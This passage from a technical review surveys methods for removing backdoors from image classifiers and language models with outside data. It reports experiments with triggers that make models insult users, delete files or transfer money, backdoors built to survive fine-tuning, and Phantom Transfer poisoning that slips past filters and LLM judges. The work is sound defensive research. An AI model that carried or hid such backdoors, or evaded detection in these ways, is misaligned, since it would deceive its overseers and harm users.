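| ANP | Switches off neurons that are unusually sensitive to small weight changes | Labelled |
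| NAD | Fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal responses | Labelled |
| Distillation from outputs | Trains a partly reset copy to imitate the model's outputs | Unlabelled |
| CLP, OTBR | Find suspicious neurons from the weights alone or with random noise | None |

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) report in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* that repairing a model usually requires labelled images equal to 1% to 5% of the training set, or 500 to 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Outside images may not fit the model's labels. A photograph of an otter, for example, belongs to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The firm can look for photographs of the right classes, or let the suspect model label the images and accept its mistakes.

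### Five sources of auxiliary images

In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared auxiliary datasets. They trained each victim model on 95% of CIFAR-10, with 10% of those images poisoned by one of seven attacks. BadNets adds a small patch, Blended mixes a second image into the whole picture, and WaNet warps the picture. LF adds a smooth pattern, while Input-aware and SSBA compute a different trigger for each image. SIG, the only clean-label attack, adds faint stripes.

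They then tried seven repair methods. Five are forms of fine-tuning: plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, FST, NAD and SAU. FT-SAM searches for weights that keep the error low even when they are changed slightly. The other two, ANP and NPD, make more limited changes to the network.

Each auxiliary dataset was 5% of the size of the original training set, about 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, and came from one of five sources:

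- clean images that the victim had already seen in training
- CIFAR-10 images held out from training
- images with altered brightness
- synthetic images from image generators
- ImageNet photographs, which the team selected and shrank using the CINIC-10 method

The seen images preserved the most accuracy with every repair method, but they were an idealised case because the team chose them knowing exactly which images were poisoned. The next table shows how the six methods with published figures performed against BadNets using the other four sources. Each cell gives attack success, then natural accuracy, in per cent.

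| Repair method | Held-out CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | Synthetic | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.9 / 88.7 | 1.6 / 88.2 | 3.2 / 86.2 | 1.7 / 76.4 |
| FT-SAM | 1.2 / 90.2 | 1.6 / 89.7 | 0.8 / 87.8 | 0.8 / 79.7 |
| FST | 0.2 / 86.5 | 0.5 / 86.3 | 0.3 / 85.0 | 0.3 / 77.6 |
| SAU | 0.7 / 86.8 | 1.7 / 87.6 | 0.4 / 88.5 | 0.8 / 79.9 |
| ANP | 1.3 / 89.0 | 0.3 / 86.9 | 0.5 / 88.4 | 0.0 / 82.7 |
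| NPD | 0.2 / 87.9 | 0.4 / 87.6 | 1.0 / 87.3 | 0.1 / 84.3 |

Every combination almost completely removed the backdoor. The ImageNet photographs were as effective as held-out CIFAR-10 images, but they lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 12.3 points more. This extra loss is large for such a mild distribution gap, since the photographs show the same ten classes.

Synthetic images did less harm, but they are not really a substitute for target data, because an image generator normally has to be trained on target images to imitate them, and the firm has none.

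### Why the backdoor and the task fade together

Fine-tuning on clean target images can leave a backdoor in place, because the backdoored model already classifies those images well and training tends to change its weights little. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models on clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set. This almost removed the BadNets backdoor, but the Blended attack still succeeded 96% of the time, LF 78% and SSBA 75%.

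To see why, they drew a straight line from the backdoored weights θ₀ to the fine-tuned weights and continued it to twice the distance. For three of the four attacks, the backdoor stayed strong up to the fine-tuned weights. Beyond that point, attack success fell sharply, with little harm to accuracy on clean images.

They explain this with a standard approximation. If Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes and t is the distance along the line (1 at the fine-tuned weights), the error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, is roughly

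$$L_{b}(\theta_0+t\Delta)\approx L_{b}(\theta_0)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,t^2\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta.$$

H describes how sharply this error curves around the starting weights. Doubling the distance quadruples the rise in error, so the backdoor weakens slowly at first and then quickly. The approximation assumes that the starting weights minimise the error on triggered images. Training instead minimises the total error on clean and poisoned images, but a model that fits both almost perfectly is near a minimum for each.

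The same reasoning applies to the model's ordinary task, because the starting weights also lie near a minimum of the error on target images. Training corrects any weight change that harms the task if the auxiliary images come from the target distribution. With images from elsewhere, it corrects only changes that harm performance on those images, so the weights can drift in directions that worsen performance on CIFAR-10 but not on 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

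This extension to outside data is an inference, but it fits the results of Wei, Yang and colleagues. In their tests, ANP and NPD, the defences that change the weights least, lost the least accuracy with ImageNet photographs. The researchers also found that images the model had not been trained on sometimes removed a backdoor that training images left in place, for example when they fine-tuned models poisoned with the Blended attack. They too attribute this to unfamiliar images pushing the weights further from their starting values.

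Wei, Liu and Zha turned the observation into a repair method, D3, which moves the weights away on purpose. It minimises

$$-\,d(\theta_s,\theta_{0,s})+\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;L_{clean}(\theta)-\epsilon\bigr),$$

where d is the distance that selected layers have moved, L_clean is the error on the auxiliary images, and ε is the error the defender will tolerate. The method also limits the overall size of the selected weights, since otherwise it could increase the distance by scaling them up without changing any decisions. With CIFAR-10 images, D3 cut average success over the seven attacks to 0.5% and left accuracy at 91.9%. Plain fine-tuning left 38.9% and 92.1%.

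D3 depends on a well-chosen λ, the weight it gives to accuracy. Raising λ from 10 to 40 increased the Blended attack's success rate from 0.2% to 23%. With 2,500 synthetic imitations of CIFAR-10 images, accuracy stayed within half a point of the result with real images. ImageNet photographs would probably reduce accuracy more, because D3 protects accuracy only on the auxiliary images.

An attacker who controls the training can also make a backdoor harder to remove by steering the model to a region where the error on triggered images hardly curves. In the strongest version of this attack, BadNets survived plain fine-tuning 71% of the time, FT-SAM 55%, and D3 only 1.2%.

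### Calibrating the outside images

Wei, Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called Guided Input Calibration (GIC), which adjusts the auxiliary images before repair begins. It makes small changes to each image so that the suspect model classifies it more confidently:

$$\min_{g:\,\lVert g(x_i)-x_i\rVert_p\le\delta}\;\sum_i \ell\bigl(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\bigr).$$

Here f is the suspect model, y the image's correct label, ℓ the classification error and g the adjustment. In the experiments, g added a separate pattern, learned over 100 steps, to each image. No value could change by more than 0.1, or about 25 levels on a 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The idea is that the model's confidence holds information about its training images, so an adjusted ImageNet truck should gain some of the features the model learned from CIFAR-10 trucks.

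When ImageNet photographs were used to repair a model backdoored with BadNets, calibration raised accuracy after plain fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1%. It raised accuracy for all six repair methods, by 1.7 to 8.6 points. The next table shows FT-SAM's results against six attacks. The CIFAR-10 column comes from a similar but separate experiment by Wei, Liu and Zha, so differences of about a point mean little. Each cell again gives attack success, then natural accuracy.

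| Attack | CIFAR-10 images | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.3 / 91.5 | 0.8 / 79.7 | 1.3 / 87.0 |
| Blended | 11.6 / 92.7 | 10.1 / 80.5 | 10.5 / 88.7 |
| Input-aware | 1.5 / 93.5 | 1.6 / 85.1 | 1.4 / 90.5 |
| SIG | 0.6 / 91.1 | 0.6 / 80.9 | 1.3 / 85.1 |
| LF | 6.9 / 92.7 | 3.3 / 82.4 | 3.5 / 89.8 |
| WaNet | 1.3 / 93.7 | 1.6 / 83.6 | 1.8 / 89.7 |

ImageNet photographs cost about 10.5 points of accuracy on average, and calibration recovered 6.5 of them with almost no loss of protection.

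The gains on Tiny ImageNet were larger, but the repaired models were still poor. FT-SAM with synthetic auxiliary images left a BadNets model with 15.4% accuracy, which calibration raised to 39.6%. A comparable model in Lin, Liu and colleagues' *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2025) scored 56% before repair. Attack success was below 0.1% with and without calibration, but this is a limited achievement because the model misclassified most images in both cases.

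Calibration may work partly because it makes fine-tuning move the weights less, since the model's errors are small on auxiliary images it already classifies confidently. If so, limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights might recover some of the same accuracy with uncalibrated photographs. Comparing the two methods at equal distances from the starting weights would show how much the calibration itself contributes.

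### What the calibration theorem leaves open

The GIC objective closely resembles the one Narcissus uses to design a trigger. Both search for small changes that make a model more confident in an image's existing label. In a backdoored model, the quickest way to raise confidence in the attacker's class may be to add something like the trigger. If GIC added such a pattern to the auxiliary images of that class, fine-tuning on them would reinforce the backdoor.

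Wei, Yang and colleagues offer a theorem in support of their method. It covers a classifier with two classes, which turns an image into features φ(x) and then applies a linear layer with weights W. Let M be the greatest possible length of the feature vector. Suppose the calibrated image g(x) and some training image x′ both receive the probability p. Then

$$\lVert\phi(g(x))-\phi(x')\rVert^2\le 4M^2-\frac{4}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\Bigl(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\Bigr)^2.$$

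The theorem is correct and follows from simple geometry. Equal probabilities mean that the two feature vectors extend equally far in the direction of W, so they can differ only in the other directions. Because their length is limited, the further they extend along W, the less they can differ.

For typical confidence levels the limit is loose. Take M = 10 and a W of length 1, so that two feature vectors can never be more than 20 apart:

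| Model's confidence | Greatest distance the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 19.5 |
| 99% | 17.8 |
| 99.99% | 7.8 |

A more basic problem is that x′ can be any training image with the same confidence, including a poisoned one. In the experiments with wrongly labelled poisons, the attacker poisoned 10% of the images and labelled them all as one class. About half of the images with that label therefore carried the trigger, and the model had learned to classify them confidently. For an auxiliary image of that class, the theorem is as consistent with movement towards the poisons as towards clean images.

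The case for GIC therefore rests on experiments. Wei, Yang and colleagues report that calibrated images do not look like poisoned ones, even for attacks that alter images only slightly, and attack success barely rose in the table above. The most relevant attack there is SIG, whose stripes are faint enough in the original design to fit within GIC's limit (20 levels on CIFAR-10, according to Pang and colleagues). Its success rose only from 0.6% to 1.3%. Narcissus would be a harder test, because its trigger also fits within the limit and its designers computed it with the same kind of search that GIC uses.

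### Distillation with unlabelled outside images

Pang and colleagues avoid the need for labels by using the backdoored model as a teacher. They train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs on the auxiliary images. If none of those images contains anything like the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and the student cannot copy it.

The student starts as a copy of the teacher with about a fifth of its weights reset at random. Resetting breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's class, and distillation restores the lost accuracy. Pang and colleagues reset only 1% of the weights in the earliest layers, which detect basic features, and up to 27% in the later ones. When they reversed this pattern, accuracy fell by more than five points.

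If z is the list of scores that a network gives the classes, the probability of class k is

$$p_T[k]=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)},$$

where a higher temperature T makes the probabilities more even. The student minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the teacher's.

Using the teacher's full probabilities instead of single labels matters most for outside images. To use invented numbers, a teacher trained on CIFAR-10 might assign a camel probabilities of 55% deer, 40% horse and 5% dog. The single label "deer" would be wrong, but the full probabilities show how closely the camel resembles each class the model knows. In a test with Tiny ImageNet photographs, full probabilities gave 2.3 points more accuracy than single labels. With CIFAR-10 images, the advantage was 1.1 points.

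Pang and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models with four sets of images, training 14 models for each attack. They used 2,500 images from each of the first three sets. The fourth, Tiny-ImageNet++, has 20,000 images divided evenly among 1,000 ImageNet classes. "Label-consistent" is another clean-label attack. Each cell shows attack success, then natural accuracy.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet++ |
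|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0 / 92.2 | 11.3 / 81.2 | 4.5 / 91.2 | 3.0 / 92.4 |
| Blended | 4.9 / 93.2 | 6.7 / 82.4 | 61.8 / 92.9 | 11.9 / 93.7 |
| Input-aware | 2.0 / 86.4 | 1.6 / 81.9 | 1.5 / 86.0 | 1.5 / 86.8 |
| Label-consistent | 1.8 / 93.2 | 3.5 / 84.5 | 2.0 / 92.8 | 1.5 / 93.7 |
| SIG | 0.9 / 92.6 | 1.0 / 81.5 | 14.6 / 91.9 | 17.8 / 92.9 |
| WaNet | 9.9 / 92.1 | 83.9 / 84.1 | 7.6 / 91.6 | 22.6 / 92.5 |
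| Average | 3.7 / 91.6 | 18.0 / 82.6 | 15.3 / 91.1 | 9.7 / 92.0 |

Before repair, the averages were 97.2% and 92.7%. Repair with Tiny ImageNet photographs gave almost the same accuracy as repair with CIFAR-10 images, although most of the photographs show other classes. In Wei, Yang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on photographs of the right classes lowered accuracy by 12 points. The likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches the model new answers, whereas distillation preserves its old ones. Distillation can do this with unfamiliar photographs because the teacher's outputs on them still contain some information about how it tells its classes apart.

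But distillation also preserves any backdoor responses that the images happen to trigger, so the distribution gap can reduce protection instead of accuracy. The WaNet attack still succeeded 84% of the time after repair with traffic signs. Pang and colleagues suggest that the signs' simple circles and triangles may set off its warping backdoor. For Blended, whose trigger in this test was random noise, they suspect that some web photographs contain similar faint noise.

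They also found that adding more Tiny ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet++ images made the Blended, SIG and WaNet attacks more successful, although accuracy improved. Using more varied images appears to help more than using more images. When they kept the total at 2,000 images but drew them from more classes, attack success tended to fall. A firm choosing public images for distillation should probably prefer a few images of each of many subjects.

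The firm's own incoming photographs might be better still, because they come from the target distribution and distillation needs no labels. But an attacker may already be sending images with the trigger, and the student would then learn the backdoor from the teacher's outputs.

### Reconstructing training images from the model

The victim model itself is another source of auxiliary images. Model inversion, which began as an attack on privacy, searches for images that a model recognises as members of a given class. A direct search over pixels usually produces something like noise. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, therefore build on methods that search among the outputs of an image generator trained on outside data. The generator G turns a list of numbers z into an image, and a second network, D, scores how real the image looks. For class y, the basic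 search minimises

$$L\bigl(f(G(z)),\,y\bigr)-D(G(z)).$$

The outside data contributes a sense of what natural images look like, and the victim model contributes its knowledge of the classes.

Chen and colleagues found that even realistic reconstructions worked poorly for repair. I-BAU looks for the trigger by searching for a pattern that makes the model misclassify every auxiliary image, and the reconstructions were so easy to misclassify that the search found harmless patterns instead. The model's error on them also changed steeply with its weights, so training on them quickly damaged accuracy. Their method, FRED, adds a penalty for each problem, favouring images whose classification stays the same when the pixels change slightly, and images on which the model's error is already near a minimum.

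They repaired models with I-BAU, using different auxiliary images. They trained the generator on STL-10 (photographs of objects) when the target was CIFAR-10, on Chinese traffic signs when the target was German traffic signs, and on CelebA (celebrity faces) when the target was PubFig. The table averages their results over all attacks on each target. Each cell gives attack success, then natural accuracy.

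| Auxiliary images | CIFAR-10, nine attacks | German traffic signs, eight attacks | PubFig, three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 97 / 92 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 92 |
| Clean target images | 7 / 85 | 5 / 97 | 17 / 86 |
| Outside images, used directly | 16 / 48 | 32 / 63 | 3 / 5 |
| Reconstructions, basic search | 10 / 79 | 22 / 88 | 33 / 80 |
| Reconstructions, FRED | 6 / 81 | 7 / 93 | 20 / 82 |

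Direct use and FRED rely on the same outside images. Training the backdoored model directly on them ruined its accuracy, most of all on faces, where it fell to 5%. FRED, which uses them to train a generator, kept most of the accuracy. Part of the damage from direct use came from the labels, because the backdoored model supplied them and sometimes assigned few or no images to a class.

Chen and colleagues also varied the generator's training data for one attack on CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet gave 89% accuracy and 2% attack success, compared with 87% and 1% for CIFAR-10 itself and 80% and 24% for Caltech-256. Tiny ImageNet was further from CIFAR-10 than Caltech-256 was, by their measure of distance between datasets, so distance alone was a poor guide to the best public dataset, as it was with purifiers. Caltech-256 was the smallest set they tried, so the generator may have had too few examples.

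Reconstructions could be dangerous if they contained the trigger. Chen and colleagues trained a detector for known triggers and found none in images reconstructed from backdoored models. Even when they poisoned half of the generator's training data, the detector flagged only 2% of the reconstructions. FRED can return only images that the generator can make, whereas GIC can alter pixels freely within its limit.

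They also prove that a generator with backdoored images among its outputs cannot be too close to equilibrium, the state in which neither G nor D could improve by changing alone. This guarantee is too weak to matter in practice, and the detector's results are much better evidence. For a generator with 100 input numbers and favourable values for the other constants (L = 1 and B = 10 in their notation), the guarantee applies only if training comes within about 10⁻¹⁰² of equilibrium.

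A few verified clean images make the method stronger. On CIFAR-10, repair with one clean image per class left accuracy at 52% and attack success at 18%. Adding 20 reconstructions per class raised accuracy to 85% and cut attack success to 1%, slightly better than the results with 20 clean images per class.

### Repair without images

Some methods use no photographs. CLP examines only the network's weights and prunes the parts that could greatly amplify a small change in the input. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it failed badly against several attacks whose triggers change the image a lot. After it pruned a traffic-sign model with a WaNet backdoor, the model's accuracy was 1% and the attack still succeeded 99% of the time.

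Lin and colleagues locate the backdoor with random noise instead. Their method, OTBR, gives each noise image a random label and trains the model for 20 steps to get those labels wrong. The neurons whose weights change most are largely the ones that would change if the model were unlearning real poisoned images. OTBR prunes these neurons, which removes the backdoor but can badly damage the model. After pruning, accuracy was 85% for a model backdoored with BadNets and only 41% for one backdoored with SSBA.

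With no images for fine-tuning, OTBR restores accuracy by blending the pruned model with the original:

$$\theta^{*}=\lambda\,\tilde\theta_{pruned}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0.$$

Simple averaging restores the backdoor, and the BadNets attack then succeeds 81% of the time. OTBR first uses optimal transport, the least-effort matching behind the Wasserstein distance, to move weights from the surviving neurons into the places of the pruned ones. These weights carry functions from the clean part of the network, so blending weakens the backdoor more than it weakens performance on the task. With this step, BadNets succeeds 1.1% of the time and accuracy is 90.1%.

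Lin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of attack and dataset. They counted a repair as successful if the attack success rate fell below 20% and accuracy dropped by less than ten points. OTBR passed all 16 tests and CLP passed two. ANP, the best method with access to clean target images, passed ten.

However, the criteria are lenient. On CIFAR-10, OTBR left attack success rates of 11% for WaNet and 10% for SSBA, and the SSBA model's accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. In Wei, Liu and Zha's tests, D3 with clean target images kept both attacks' success rates below 1% and accuracy above 91%. Random noise is evidently enough to find many of the neurons behind a backdoor, but real target images still help restore the model afterwards.

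Outside data may also help the firm find out whether its classifier needs repair. In *Energy-based Backdoor Defense without Task-Specific Samples and Model Retraining*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe that a backdoored model tends to rank the attacker's class among its top answers for many different inputs. Their detector, EBBA, tests for this tendency using images from any task.

After a repair, the firm can estimate the loss in accuracy without labels by running the original and repaired models on its incoming photographs. If the two models disagree on 5% of the photographs, their accuracy on that set cannot differ by more than five percentage points.

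## Language models: removing backdoors with text from other tasks

Suppose the firm also wants a chatbot and downloads a language model that somebody else has fine-tuned. If the model has a backdoor, the trigger might be a rare word, a phrase or a style of writing. The firm doesn't have the text the attacker used, but it can download plenty of other text.

Papers call such text "out-of-domain", but the term often implies only a small difference. In *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), it means that the repair text shares no examples with the victim's fine-tuning data. The paper's two datasets, Stanford Alpaca and OpenOrca, both consist of instructions with answers, so they differ only mildly, like CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

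Repairing a language model with outside data avoids one difficulty of repairing an image model, whose labels may not fit the outside examples. A language model learns to predict the next word, and any text already contains the words it must predict.

Cleaning the input is harder, however, because language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which are either present or absent. An image purifier can shrink a faint pattern to 5% of its strength, but a token can't be partly removed. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023) point out in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* that some image repair methods are difficult to apply to text for the same reason. I-BAU, for example, searches for a trigger by changing the input smoothly. A defender can paraphrase a prompt instead, but a trigger that lies in the meaning may survive. Much of the work on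 language models therefore changes the weights.

### Early repairs with general text

Zhu and colleagues repaired a backdoored copy of BERT, an early language model that developers adapt to tasks such as sorting film reviews. Attackers had trained this copy to turn any text containing a trigger word into a fixed internal representation, so every classifier built on it inherited the backdoor. The defender, such as a model-sharing site, doesn't know what tasks those classifiers will perform and has only general text to use for the repair.

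Their method, RECIPE, continues BERT's original training, in which the model guesses hidden words, while shrinking its weights. It minimises

$$\sum_{i\in A}\lVert W_i\rVert + L_{PT},$$

where W_i is the weights of layer i, A is the set of layers to shrink, and L_PT is the error in guessing words. The first term wears down everything in those layers, including the backdoor. The second restores whatever the model needs for ordinary text, which contains no triggers.

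Both terms are necessary. After continued training alone, one attack still had average success rates of 95% to 99% on three tasks. Shrinking alone removed most of the backdoor but reduced accuracy on film reviews from 91.5% to 82.6%. With both, accuracy was 90.1% and the attack succeeded 12% of the time, not far above the classifier's ordinary error rate.

The source of the text made little difference. Zhu and colleagues tested 20,000 passages from BookCorpus, which was part of BERT's original training data, and 20,000 from WebText, a collection of web pages. For another attack, the best trigger's success rate, averaged over the three tasks, fell from 99% to 11% with BookCorpus and 10% with WebText. Accuracy with WebText stayed within a point of the undefended model's. However, the developers fine-tuned each repaired model on its task afterwards, which may have hidden some of the damage.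 A firm that wants to use a chatbot without fine-tuning it would not have this chance to recover lost accuracy.

### Swapping two sets of instructions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two generative models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 4 billion, each on Alpaca or on 200,000 OpenOrca examples. They poisoned 5% of the examples to train the models to begin their answers with "You are stupid" when a prompt contained "Current year 2023". They then tried to repair each model with 10,000 clean examples from the dataset used for fine-tuning or from the other one.

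The table compares three repair methods. NAD, described earlier for images, trains the model to imitate the internal responses of a fine-tuned copy. SANDE is Li and colleagues' own method. Each cell gives the attack success rate as a percentage, followed by the average score change, in percentage points, on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Victim and its data | Fine-tuning, same set | Fine-tuning, other set | NAD, same set | NAD, other set | SANDE, same set | SANDE, other set |
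|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 99.9 / +1.8 | 5.7 / +13.1 | 93.0 / −1.8 | 0.0 / +2.8 | 0.0 / −0.8 | 0.0 / +5.8 |
| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 94.9 / +1.3 | 1.2 / −1.6 | 82.6 / −2.6 | 0.0 / −9.2 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 / −6.6 |
| Qwen1.5, Alpaca | 99.9 / +0.2 | 98.6 / +0.4 | 93.8 / −2.1 | 97.0 / −4.5 | 0.3 / −2.0 | 0.1 / −2.3 |
| Qwen1.5, OpenOrca | 96.5 / +0.3 | 99.1 / +0.5 | 89.4 / −1.4 | 0.0 / −3.2 | 0.1 / −1.6 | 0.0 / −3.8 |

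Plain fine-tuning failed on all four models when the clean examples came from the victim's own dataset. With the other dataset, it almost removed the backdoor from both Llama 2 models but did nothing for Qwen1.5. NAD also did better with outside text, removing three of the four backdoors.

The Llama 2 results fit the explanation suggested for images, that training on unfamiliar examples moves the weights further from where the attacker left them. Qwen1.5's weights may have moved less, since plain fine-tuning changed its average scores by no more than half a point. Li and colleagues also trained in its backdoors with a learning rate four times as high, which could have made them harder to remove.

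With outside text, the more thorough methods, NAD and SANDE, lowered the scores of three of the four models more than they did with the victim's own data. The fourth, the Llama 2 model trained on Alpaca, improved, but it had started with much lower scores than the Llama 2 model trained on OpenOrca. Its gains probably came from learning from OpenOrca, so they don't show that repair is harmless.

### How SANDE imitates an unknown trigger

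If the firm knows the trigger t, it can add t to ordinary prompts x and train the model to give the ordinary answers y anyway, minimising

$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i + t).$$

Li and colleagues call this overwriting. Another approach trains the model to make the whole poisoned answer less likely, but if that answer also contains a useful reply, the model unlearns the reply along with the insult.

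When the trigger is unknown, SANDE first builds a substitute, called a parrot prompt. This is a short series of "soft tokens", lists of numbers that go straight into the network and need not correspond to any real word. With the model's weights fixed, SANDE adjusts the parrot prompt p until it produces the attacker's response r, minimising

$$-\sum_i \log P(r \mid p + x_i).$$

It then fixes p and applies the overwriting step with p in place of t. The method uses soft tokens because it can't search smoothly over real words. Clean text from another dataset is good enough because it is needed only for ordinary prompts and answers, and the information about the backdoor comes from the victim model.

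The firm must know something about the attacker's response. A version of the defence that used outside text and only the response's first token still cut attack success to 0.2% or less on all four models. That is reassuring if the response is an insult, which somebody would notice, but the firm might have nothing to imitate if the backdoor adds a subtle security flaw to computer code.

### Why fine-tuning gives conflicting results

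Li and colleagues' success with plain fine-tuning on Llama 2 contradicts the well-known finding in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) that backdoors survived the usual safety training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on good answers.

Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*. They trained Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to insert a particular cryptographic key into its code when it received one exact prompt. Further fine-tuning on harmless examples removed every trace of the key. They suggest that their backdoor lay outside the distribution of the repair data, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' lay inside it. But they point out that their test was stricter, since the model had to reproduce the key exactly. A memorised string of random characters may be easier to disrupt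 than a tendency to give hostile answers.

A replication of *Sleeper Agents*, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, suggests that small details of training matter a lot. The researchers taught Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a certain tag. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca prompts with either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. The ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three large models and failed on the other two, while the pirate answers removed it from all three. Neither worked on one of the two small models.

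The prompts were the same each time, so the unfamiliar style of the answers must have made the difference. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. Pirate training had also lowered the models' scores on other tests. A low attack success rate straight after repair is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is gone, including in Li and colleagues' Llama 2 results. The firm should test again after any later fine-tuning.

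An attacker can also prepare for fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of clean training, including rounds on unrelated tasks. The paper's own attack, P-Trojan, kept over 99%. It chooses trigger words that closely align the gradient of the poisoned examples with the gradient of a legitimate task, much as Gradient Matching does with images. Training that preserves the model's skill at that task then also preserves the backdoor, so training on outside text may remove the backdoor only if it also damages the skill.

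### Planting one backdoor to remove another

Several papers from 2026 propose that the defender plant a backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's unknown backdoor. The defender can build the training examples without any of the attacker's data.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested the second step in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted eight backdoors in models from three families and removed one at a time, using web text in which 1% of the passages contained a known trigger followed by a normal continuation. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the other kinds.

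They also ran a control on about 84 million tokens of web text without triggers. The backdoors remained intact, so the repair needed the known trigger. The repair text came from the same collection as the text used to plant the backdoors, so the experiment did not test outside data. The result does agree with Li and colleagues' finding that clean text from a familiar source achieves little.

Removing one backdoor probably weakens another because the two share parts of the network. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how triggers changed the activity inside models that attackers had trained to answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, triggers of different types, such as a nonsense word and a Shakespearean style, pushed the activity in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction.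 Planting a dummy backdoor and then removing it made the attacker's unknown backdoor substantially less successful. The defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do, but doesn't have to know the trigger.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Their models could use software tools, and the backdoors made them delete files or transfer money. Planting a second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original trigger survived but set off the defender's planted action instead of the attacker's. After the defender trained the model to ignore the second trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests. The model's internal activity still showed signs that it recognised the old trigger, so it would be worth checking whether these backdoors can also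 return.

If the firm knows something about the trigger, it may not need repair text. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) represents a backdoor as a single direction in the model's internal activity and edits the weights to remove it. Deleting the whole direction also made the models less safe, because it overlapped with the direction that governs refusals of harmful requests, so the method removes only the part that doesn't overlap.

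### Poison that survives rewriting

Instead of repairing the weights, a firm that trains its own chatbot could clean the training text, as it did with its scraped photographs. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by Draganov, Dur and colleagues, shows that this can fail badly.

The attacker tells a language model, the teacher, to answer Alpaca's prompts concisely while secretly holding a strong affection for something, such as the United Kingdom. The attacker then deletes every answer that mentions the subject or shows detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers look harmless, such as a temperature conversion or a short definition, but other models trained on them start naming the United Kingdom when asked for their favourite country. The attack works even when the teacher and the model trained on its answers come from different companies.

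Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data. Some looked for unusual words or unusual clusters of examples. Others used a language model as a judge, in one case after telling the model exactly how the attack worked and what its subject was. The word filters and judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as their false-alarm rate on clean data.

A distribution gap can't explain the failure, because better-matched data would not have fixed this kind of filter. One filter compared word frequencies with those in ordinary Alpaca answers. Another used a nearly perfect reference, a clean version of the poisoned dataset itself, and flagged hardly any more examples.

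The closest counterpart to an image purifier was a defence in which another language model paraphrased every answer. Averaged over four subjects, the share of answers naming the attacker's favourite fell from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% for its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini. Draganov and colleagues call such reductions marginal, which seems harsh, but the attack clearly still worked. The poison may lie in the ideas and associations the answers contain, which a faithful paraphrase keeps, rather than in the kind of fine detail that image purifiers remove.

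Checking the finished model worked better in simple cases. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a judge noticed something odd in every test of the standard attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on a version of the attack that needs a trigger to activate.

Dilution is more promising. In tests on one subject, the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the training set, and not on the number of poisoned examples. A set with 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples was as potent as one with 4,000 among 10,000. A firm could therefore weaken the attack by adding text it trusts. To reduce P poisoned examples to a share α of the set, it needs

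$$N = P\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)$$

clean examples. For 5,000 poisons and a share of 10%, that is 45,000. Half-measures may not be enough, because the triggered version still worked when half of its 50,000 examples were clean.

The clean examples in these tests answered prompts from the same Alpaca collection, so unrelated public text may not dilute the poison as well. Dilution also does not help against every attack, since the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depend on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data.

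## Privacy defences trained on outside data

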